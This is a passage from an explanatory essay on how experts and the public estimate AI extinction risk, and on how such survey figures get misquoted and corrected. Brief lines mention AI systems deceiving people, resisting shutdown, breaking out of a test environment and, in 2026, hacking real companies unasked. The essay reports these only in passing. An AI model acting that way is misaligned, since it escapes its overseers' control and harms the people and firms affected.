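Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances overall, perhaps because naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine. The shares answering 10% or more were much closer, at 51% and 47%, and that gap is small enough to be chance. The medians exaggerate it because people like round numbers. When 47% answer 10% or more and the median is 5%, hardly anyone can have answered between 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion moves the median straight from one to the other. Nearly half of these 1,321 researchers saw at least a 10% chance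 of extinction from AI advances and half put it at 5% or less, so a campaigner and a sceptic could each truthfully quote the figure that suits them.

When respondents had to divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes, the mean for the worst outcome was 9% rather than 16.2%. Wording affected dates even more. Respondents expected an even chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but an even chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116, though an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are a reason not to treat the combined forecasts as an accurate guide. They also cite a study in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold, depending on whether the question included examples of low-probability events.

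### Where "half of AI researchers" comes from

In spring 2023, many people heard that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct from an inability to control AI. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, made this claim in a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*. In a *New York Times* essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, they added that the figure came from a survey of more than 700 people.

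The survey was the 2022 edition by Grace and colleagues, and 738 researchers did take part. To keep it short, the team gave many questions to only some of them. The question about inability to control AI received 162 answers, with a median of 10%, so the "half" was about 81 people. The slogan used that median rather than the lower one of 5%, which came from 149 answers to the general question about AI advances.

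A random sample of 162 can represent 738 people fairly well, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. It is harder to know how well the 738 represented AI researchers, because they were only 17% of those contacted. When the team repeated the control question in 2023, 51% of 661 people gave at least 10%, so the finding held up for that wording. The slogan's faults are omissions, since it left out that respondents were judging extinction together with permanent disempowerment, that the question set no date, and that a slightly different question gave a lower median.

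Critics also object to who ran the survey and who chose to answer it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey's backers with effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the threats to humanity's existence, and Grace and colleagues list Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as their funders. In 2023, 15% of the researchers they contacted replied. The team paid participants and said little about the subject in the invitation, to avoid attracting only people who were worried about AI. Response rates were similar across most of the groups the team checked, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI. However, those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher odds of an extremely bad outcome. Thinking about the risk may have made them more concerned,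 or they may have thought about it more because they were already concerned.

It is just as easy to make a slogan out of the claim that AI researchers aren't worried about extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked people who had written papers on AI what one thing about it worried them most, and 3,718 replied. Only 3% named existential risk, against 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the survey team, answers "Our survey suggests not". But the question can't show that, because a researcher can name misinformation as the greatest worry and still put the chance of extinction at 10%. Some of those who named malicious use may have had engineered pandemics in mind, and another 4% worried most about alignment and control.

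O'Donovan and colleagues published their survey in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024. Under 8% of the people they invited responded. They argue that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Their own question didn't suggest an answer, so the responses are good evidence of what these researchers put first, whereas the survey by Grace and colleagues is evidence of how likely researchers say an outcome is when asked about it.

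### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The newer surveys reached different people and asked about different events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that if current practice continued, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. A headline that presented this as near-certain doom would be misleading, because the definition of catastrophe covered financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. The risks that stayed above 10% even with practical countermeasures included unemployment and inequality, which could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone.

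In May and June 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The public's median was 35%. The panel also considered a much larger catastrophe, related to AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2100. Assuming AI matched or surpassed the best humans by 2030, the figures were 1% and 10%.

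The 10% figure is a conditional probability, so a journalist can't quote it as the experts' forecast. To get an overall figure, a forecaster has to weight each scenario by how likely it is. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance, and treated every other case as slow, would combine the panel's figures for 2100 like this:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

The institute made a related mistake in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the survey had actually asked what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. A panellist who was sure that the outcome would be ambiguous and that 23% of colleagues would call it rapid would answer 23%, while thinking that rapid progress was very unlikely to be the majority verdict. The accurate statement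 is that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

Some surveys draw on people who are already concerned. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that at a Harvard event on existential risk, the median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was in the 40–60% range. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people in February 2026. In a discussion of that survey, a commenter said the group was heavily selected for its views, and the person who replied accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk. These figures accurately describe what those audiences think.

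| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 40–60% range |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
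| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The table can't show whether the typical AI researcher has become more worried since 2023, because both the questions and the people changed. Two 2026 reports suggest that views have shifted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that, within nine months, its panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. In the 2023 survey, 35%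 had said that somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic. But wanting a slowdown doesn't necessarily mean thinking catastrophe is likely, since people can want one to protect jobs or because a 1% chance of extinction seems far too high to them.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Communicators may leave out these qualifications because they expect readers to trust an uncertain source less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in all, including one on the BBC News website. Readers saw a fact, on a subject such as migration or global warming, with or without a statement of its uncertainty. The statement was either a numerical range or a sentence saying that the true figure might be higher or lower.

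Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A communicator who has a range should therefore print it instead of a vague warning. These experiments don't fully settle the matter for AI, because a range around a migration figure reflects the limits of a measurement and is usually narrow. "Between 0.4% and 50%" reflects disagreement between people, and the true chance may lie outside it. It would be clearer to say which group gave which estimate.

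Readers can also misunderstand words for probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its terms fixed meanings, so that "very likely" means more than 90% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. When David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked 223 people to read sentences from IPCC reports, they took both terms to mean something closer to 50%. In a later study in 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

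On its own, "unlikely" would be almost useless for describing catastrophic AI risk. On the IPCC's scale it covers anything below 33%, so a superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% and a safety leader who puts it at 25% could both use it. Readers who took the word to mean something closer to 50% would end up with a figure higher than either. If the word is used for readability, the figure should follow it, along with who gave it.

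### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticise more than the wording. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters can estimate a probability in three ways and that none works for this risk. Forecasters can count similar past events, but the available analogies are loose and each gives a different answer. They can calculate from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory of AI. Or they can rely on personal judgement, but the event is so rare that a forecaster's record can't show whether that judgement is reliable.

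A forecaster can have an excellent record on elections and wars and still be badly wrong about extinction, because a common way of scoring forecasts hardly distinguishes one very small probability from another. Judges often score a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 0.1% and the forecaster says 1%, the mistake adds an average penalty of (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. That is too little to notice, although the estimate is ten times too high.

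Debate doesn't seem to close the gap either. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project involving 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. Neither group changed its estimate much, and learning the answer to the best single question they found would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

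Grace and colleagues accept that subject specialists often forecast badly, and that their own results show it. They respond that researchers know the technology and its past surprises, and that an average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging works when people err independently, but it won't remove a mistake that most of them share, such as relying on the same few published estimates.

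A stronger reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to judge how much a law would reduce the risk, even if they refuse to write the number down. On a simple reckoning, a law that costs *c* is worth passing if it lowers the probability of a loss *L* by more than *c*/*L*. A legislator who votes against it because of its cost has in effect judged that the reduction is smaller than that. The estimate can be rough, because the legislator only has to decide whether it is above or below *c*/*L*. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the loss from extinction is so large that almost any probability would justify almost any law. They prefer policies that make sense whatever one believes about the odds, such as making institutions better able to withstand shocks. Inspecting AI companies might qualify, but a worldwide ban on superintelligence probably wouldn't.

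The experts' unreliability does not mean that the true risk is lower than their estimates. When their forecasts about the pace of AI have been tested, they have often been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematics, but Klainerman lists a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Underestimating the speed of AI is different from underestimating its danger, but the panel thought a global catastrophe by 2100 was five times more likely if progress was rapid.

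Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against treating any single figure as a measured risk, but their case doesn't rule out reporting the figures. When a journalist reports that researchers disagree and by how much, readers learn something true about the researchers.

### Repairing a sentence

The sentence "Half of AI researchers say there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity" can be made accurate in a few steps.

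The first fix is to say who answered the survey and when. For example, "half of AI researchers" becomes "about half of the 661 AI researchers who answered one survey question in October 2023".

The researchers weren't judging extinction alone, so "wipe out humanity" should become "cause human extinction or leave people permanently and severely disempowered". The question specified a failure to control advanced AI as the cause and gave no date, so the sentence should include both details. "A 10% chance" should become "at least a 10% chance", because some researchers gave much higher figures.

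In October 2023, about half of the 661 AI researchers who answered one survey question saw at least a 10% chance that people would at some point fail to control advanced AI, and that this would cause human extinction or leave people permanently and severely disempowered.

That version is accurate, but the writer chose the question with the highest figures. The next version uses all four questions and leaves out the detail that applies to only one: "In October 2023, researchers gave very different answers when asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similar disaster. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more, and the median answer was 5% or 10%."

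Readers still need to know how far to trust these figures. A writer could explain this in two more sentences: "Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and a group of expert forecasters questioned in 2022 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at well under 1%. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so no one can check them against past cases."

A placard needs a shorter version, which could read: "AI researchers disagree about whether AI could end humanity or take away its power for good. In a 2023 survey, the typical estimate was 5% to 10%." This leaves out the response rate and the forecasters, which a longer text could include. Before printing it, the writer could ask test readers to think aloud as they read, and check whether anyone takes "5% to 10%" to mean that scientists have measured the danger.

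## What do people already believe about the dangers of AI?

A test reader who thinks aloud about that placard already has some idea of what AI is and how it could go wrong. Researchers have interviewed Americans about AI at length, asked people who rejected the 2023 extinction statement to explain why, and asked Germans to rate dozens of imagined futures. Pollsters also ran a burst of surveys in autumn 2026, after Coxon's warning.

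### Faults and villains

In October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, researchers from the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to present social issues to the public, interviewed 25 Americans over Zoom for about two hours each. They asked open questions about technology and AI, then about its use in policing, child welfare and health care. The team normally reported a way of thinking only if it appeared in the large majority of interviews, according to the institute's *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI*, which describes the method.

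Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues (2021) report in their main brief that people called any impressive new device "AI". They thought of Alexa and Fitbit more readily than of robots taking over. When they did talk about robots, they assumed that AI constantly improves and will eventually replace people. Some thought this was inevitable, while others thought it was impossible wherever care is needed. One participant said that a robot looking after children was as unrealistic as "a dress made of water".

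The interviewees attributed harm either to a glitch, which made it an exception, or to someone using a good tool for a bad purpose. Loss of control fits neither explanation, because the system works much as its training shaped it to and nobody involved means any harm. A listener who hears that an AI system broke out of its test environment can easily assume it was a bug, and will expect the next version to be fine.

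FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes much the same patterns after several years of chatbots. People set AI against humans, think of it as a product that some can afford and others can't, and blame "bad actors" when it does damage. They also worry that relying on it will make people lazier and worse at relationships. Some of this repeats the 2021 brief almost word for word, so it is weaker evidence that beliefs have stayed the same than new interviews would be. People have probably become less trusting of the technology industry. The 2020 interviewees assumed that it meant well, but in the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll described below, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

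The FrameWorks Institute compared its interviewees' beliefs about AI with those of 11 researchers and advocates who worked on problems such as biased policing software. By the experts' account, talk of AI taking over is a science-fiction distraction from the real problem, and the institute recommends a definition of AI partly because it calms fears of a takeover. A researcher worried about loss of control would consider such talk partly right. The choice of experts therefore determines which lay beliefs count as mistakes.

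Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts about AI in general for *Reflection of Its Creators*, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The two groups held similar views but expressed them slightly differently. Both judged AI largely by how far it shares the traits that make people human, and both talked about it as something people make and use. Interviewees in both groups also criticised its lack of transparency and the pursuit of profit behind it, and many wanted people to supervise it in high-stakes settings such as health care.

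This seems to conflict with FrameWorks' finding that people regard technology as objective and overlook the humans behind it. The interviews may have prompted different thoughts, since FrameWorks asked about software that makes predictions about patients and suspects. Either way, communicators shouldn't assume the public is unaware that companies and programmers shape AI.

Both studies used open interviews, as the mental-models method does, but neither set out to map how people think a catastrophe would happen.

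### Why some people reject the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has twice surveyed Americans on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the first survey, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. For the second, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it recruited 1,101 new respondents through a website for paid research volunteers and asked them to explain their answers. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and an explanation could fall under more than one.

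The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems matter more, often climate change. Another 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said that it was not a threat yet. One person thought the danger was far off because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Only 8.8% argued that people would keep AI under control. Some of them thought that a machine can do only what people program it to do, and one didn't see why the computer "cannot just be shut off". A further 5% thought AI could not cause harm, usually because it has no feelings or consciousness, and two people mentioned that it has no body.

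These last three groups hold the beliefs that AI safety researchers most often try to correct, but together the groups make up at most 14.4% of those who disagreed. Explaining why an off switch might fail would not answer someone who thinks climate change is more urgent.

The statement's wording probably produced some of the objections. It places AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to the comparison ("It's not nuclear war bad"). Someone could reject the statement for that reason and still want governments to regulate AI.

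The "not yet" answers are harder to interpret. Many respondents seemed to reason that nobody needs to prepare now because today's AI can't cause extinction. That follows only if the danger would arrive slowly, or if people could deal with it quickly once they saw it coming. Few respondents defended either assumption, perhaps because nobody asked them to.

Rethink Priorities warns that people may invent reasons after they have made up their minds, so answering their stated objections might not change their views. The sample was young, with a median age of 30, and the team did not weight it to match the population. The team also wrote in 2023, when Siri was more representative of AI than it is now.

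### Seventy-one futures in Germany

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI about the same 71 short scenarios. Each person rated a random 15 on six-point scales for whether the development would happen within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. A likelihood score of −20 means that the average answer leaned slightly towards "will not happen", and is not a probability.

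| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| has its own consciousness | −11 | −52 | 51 | 27 |
| considers humans a threat | −12 | −47 | 39 | 23 |
| can optimise itself | 45 | 58 | 43 | 30 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |

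On average, the public leaned towards expecting a loss of control within ten years but against expecting the destruction of humanity. Experts leaned against both, and very strongly against the second. But experts rated criminal misuse as both more likely and riskier than the public did. They were also more confident that AI would improve itself, the first step in many warnings about loss of control.

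The expert figures are less reliable than they look. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so about 25 experts rated any one scenario, compared with about 230 members of the public. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and by email. Most worked in Germany, and more than half described their knowledge of AI as "basic" or "well-informed" and did not call themselves experts. Other expert groups, such as the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026, would have answered very differently.

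In the ratings of good and bad, the public gave AI destroying humanity −43, oddly close to AI making people lonely (−44) and less negative than criminal misuse (−66). Experts gave the destruction of humanity −81. Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative than experts about AI destroying humanity, but their own figures show that experts felt more negative.

Hardly anyone can believe that extinction is no worse than loneliness. The median public participant finished the survey in 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each rating, so people probably recorded a quick feeling about each phrase. Brauner and colleagues accept that they measured gut reactions more than considered judgements. Their figures are useful for showing which ideas sound plausible or alarming at first hearing, but much less useful as forecasts.

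They also conclude that experts give less weight to risk than the public does. When they compared individuals, perceived benefit counted about three times as much as perceived risk in an expert's overall judgement, and about twice as much in a lay person's. When they compared scenarios, risk carried nearly the same weight in both groups. So it isn't clear whether experts and the public weigh dangers differently or just see different dangers and benefits.

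### The 2026 polls

American newspapers and broadcasters published several polls in the weeks after Coxon resigned. The headline percentages vary widely, and an earlier poll found a much lower figure.

| Poll | When | Who answered | What they answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
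| Politico | September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Politico | As above | As above | "Almost certain" that AI could do so | 17% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | American adults | Worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | American adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

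These figures come from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (The Argument, 2026); Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), for the Politico poll; CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026); and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The gap between 27% and 73% is far too large to be chance. A Quinnipiac University Poll of 1,316 adults in May 2026, for example, had a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. The gap exists mainly because the pollsters measured different things. Quinnipiac measured concern, and a person can be "somewhat concerned" about an event they consider very unlikely, such as a house fire. The 73% consists of 35% who were "somewhat concerned" and 38% who were "very concerned". Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" also covers a threat that people manage to stop. The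 Argument's voters had to judge that extinction was likely, a much stronger claim.

The Politico respondents judged how likely extinction was, but "moderate" is as vague as "unlikely", so we can't tell from the poll whether the public thinks extinction is more likely than AI researchers do. The respondents also didn't say how they felt about the risk. Landymore's title describes the majority as "terrified", which doesn't follow from their seeing a moderate chance of extinction. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is closer to the result.

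Some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, since The Argument polled voters three months before Coxon's post and the other pollsters published after it. But the polls also worded their questions differently, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributed. A repeated question is better evidence of change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that from 2023 to September 2026, the share concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

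That split may grow if people come to see the danger as one party's issue. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and conservatives may have followed his lead, though the poll can't show why the groups diverged. The split is narrower on other questions. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate chance of destruction, and the two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain" of it.

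People's answers about what to do also depend on the choices a poll gives them. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough that development should pause outright. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaigner for a pause could quote the 48% accurately and still mislead, because many of those people might prefer a slowdown if a pollster offered one.

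Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers worried them more, and 52% picked people using AI to harm humanity while 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing so. This fits the "bad actors" pattern in FrameWorks' interviews and the German ratings, where misuse was the danger people most expected. But a third of Americans is a large audience for a warning about loss of control, and many of the 52% may worry about both.

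### Widely feared and rarely a priority

Most Americans express some worry about AI, but few vote on it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and listed AI.

About 7% of voters who thought extinction likely (2 in 27) put AI among their top two issues, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). Rounding makes both figures rough, but on this evidence, believing that AI will probably end humanity hardly changes how highly a person ranks it as an issue.

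AI continued to rank low among public concerns after September. In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). The economy, health care and the Iran war topped the list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), and the share of Americans naming inflation as their top issue reached a new high (YouGov, *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue*, 2026).

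The way polls ask about AI partly explains why more people say they are concerned about it than name it as a top issue. When pollsters ask people whether AI concerns them, they bring up the subject themselves, and respondents can say yes without ranking AI above anything else. When voters choose their top two issues, they can pick AI only by leaving out something else. The EPA's list of alarming hazards had the same weakness as the first kind of question.

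The kind of danger also affects how highly people rank it. People feel inflation every time they shop, whereas many think of extinction as a future event, as Rethink Priorities' "not yet" group did. Voters may also rank highest the issues that help them choose between candidates, and AI gives them little help. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

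Many people worry most about a more ordinary danger from AI. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

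People can rank AI low among their concerns and still support action on it. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Such support is easy to express and may shrink once opponents explain the downsides, but it suggests that a politician could regulate AI without persuading the public that AI matters more than inflation.

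### What people know about AI systems

How worried people are about AI is a poor guide to how much they know about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a summer survey of 5,154 adults, of whom 59% said they understood the basics of AI. On average, respondents correctly judged 48% of 12 statements about it. Daily users were nearly as likely as Americans overall to describe themselves as worried (48% compared with half).

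Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults about abilities more closely tied to catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey. Just under half correctly judged whether AI systems can deceive people, and fewer correctly judged whether the systems can resist being shut down. People who don't know that an AI system can deceive have little reason to wonder whether its developers would notice if it had a hidden aim.

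### Lay beliefs and the expert model

The table below compares these beliefs with the expert model sketched in the previous section. "Missing" means people tend to leave out a link that the experts include, and "mistaken" means the evidence contradicts the belief. Where experts are also divided, a leaflet shouldn't present the lay belief as an error. In the last two rows, the gap is in the expert model.

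How common most of these beliefs are is unknown. Finding out would take interviews about catastrophe itself, followed by a questionnaire.

| What people believe | Who found it | Set against the expert model | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do only what people program it to do | Rethink Priorities | Developers train these systems, and in 2026 some hacked into real companies without being asked | Mistaken |
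| AI must be conscious or have feelings to be dangerous | Rethink Priorities | Misuse requires neither, and the argument about loss of control requires only a system that pursues a goal | Mistaken |
| Harm comes from bad people using a good tool | Conklin and colleagues | True of misuse, but leaves out goals acquired in training and competition between developers | Missing |
| AI isn't dangerous yet, so the problem can wait | Rethink Priorities | Leaves out the time needed to build safeguards and pass laws; experts dispute how fast AI will advance | Missing |
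| AI systems don't deceive people or resist being shut down | Bryson Gillette | Leaves out the possibility that a system hides its aims, which would make detection harder | Missing |
| People can always switch AI off | Rethink Priorities | Safety researchers in Field's survey firmly disagreed, while academics on average were close to neutral | Disputed among experts too |
| When AI misbehaves, it is a glitch | Conklin and colleagues | Experts disagree about whether systems have aims of their own that could explain such behaviour | Disputed among experts too |
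| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | Landymore | A few experts come close to this, but the typical researcher in 2023 said 5% or 10% | Disputed among experts too |
| Other problems should come first | Rethink Priorities and Jain | The model traces causes and can't rank AI against climate change or the cost of living | A point experts overlook |
| The pursuit of profit, unequal access and lost jobs are part of the danger | Jensen and colleagues, Conklin and colleagues, and Ortutay and Sanders | The model includes competition between companies but not who gains and who loses from it | A point experts overlook |

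## How can a wrong belief about AI be corrected, and how would you know it worked?

Only two of the beliefs in that table are plainly mistaken: that AI can do only what people program it to do, and that it must be conscious or have feelings to be dangerous. A leaflet can explain why they are wrong. Experts disagree about others, such as whether people could always switch an AI off, and a writer who "corrects" the public on these is taking one side of the dispute. Most research on correcting false beliefs concerns vaccines, climate change and conspiracy theories, so its advice fits the two mistakes much better than the disputed beliefs.

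### Why a denial isn't enough

In a standard experiment, people read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report implies that somebody had carelessly stored flammable liquids there, and a later one retracts this. When researchers ask what could have caused the explosions, many people still mention the liquids. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, it occurs even in people who demonstrably remember the correction.

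*Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* gives a possible explanation for why people keep relying on retracted claims. Retracting the cause of an event leaves a gap in the story, and readers seem to prefer a complete story with a discredited fact in it to an incomplete one. If a later report blames a fire on arson, for example, readers can fill the gap with that and rely less on the retracted cause, although in most experiments they still rely on it to some extent.

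Lewandowsky, Cook and 20 other researchers turned such findings into practical advice in *The Debunking Handbook 2020*. They recommend stating the truth, warning that a myth is coming, stating it once, explaining how it misleads, and then stating the truth again. Their example is the claim that climate change must be natural because the climate has always changed naturally. They compare this to concluding that a murder victim died of natural causes because other people have. The replacement explanation should account for as much as the myth did without being more complicated. If the facts are too complicated to state briefly, it may be better to begin with why the myth is wrong.

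*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), reports that corrections work best when they give detailed reasons, and that they work about equally well whether the fact or the myth comes first and whether the tone is polite or rude. Corrections seldom backfire by strengthening the false belief, which was a common fear a decade ago.

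Corrections fade, mainly because people forget them. One study found some benefit after two years, but in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* the benefit disappeared within a week. Alarming false claims may also be harder to correct fully. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found that corrections reduced the influence of positive and negative false claims equally, but the negative claims had influenced people more to begin with, so some of their influence remained.

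### Do corrections work on scientific subjects?

In a widely cited 2023 paper, *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín combined 205 results from 74 reports and concluded that efforts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, unsuccessful.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, explained what was wrong with that average by imagining a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost (+5) with the five pounds not lost (−5) gives zero, although the diet achieved half of its goal. The meta-analysis had done something similar. Suppose people's belief in a false claim is 20 out of 100 before they hear it, 60 afterwards, and 40 once they have read a correction. Averaging the 20 points the correction removed (+20) with the 20 it left in place (−20) also gives zero, although the correction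 undid half of the increase in belief.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the journal that ran the meta-analysis. Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the method in a published reply. They said an effect of zero meant that the correction removed as much misinformation as survived, and that most of the experiments had measured only one of these amounts. But they agreed that the effect of corrections alone was *d* = 0.39, and said they had never suggested that corrections had no effect.

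The figure *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers spread. A *d* of 0.39 means that a typical person who has read a correction believes the false claim less strongly than roughly 65% of people who haven't. The true effect may be smaller, because Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers avoid publishing studies in which corrections failed.

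In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested what makes a correction work. In two experiments, 2,193 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Most of them then discussed it with an AI model that argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the exchange at a time: they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, replaced the conversation with a single message, or told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them. None of these changes substantially weakened the correction's effect. It shrank only when they told the AI to persuade people without using evidence or arguments.

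A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, so the researchers could check whether beliefs weakened just because people rated them twice.

A writer can therefore be open about wanting to correct a belief, as long as the text includes the reasons. But the participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, and the evidence clearly contradicts many of the theories they believed. On a disputed question, an accurate but one-sided set of facts might change people's beliefs just as much.

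### FrameWorks' definition of AI

After its first interviews, the FrameWorks Institute spent about two years testing what to tell people about AI. Its 2026 brief draws on research with 8,255 Americans that ended in August 2024. The brief recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are".

Before reading the added statement that AI has no consciousness, some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over". FrameWorks writes that the statement "seemingly reassured" them, and that they began to talk about AI as a technology people can control.

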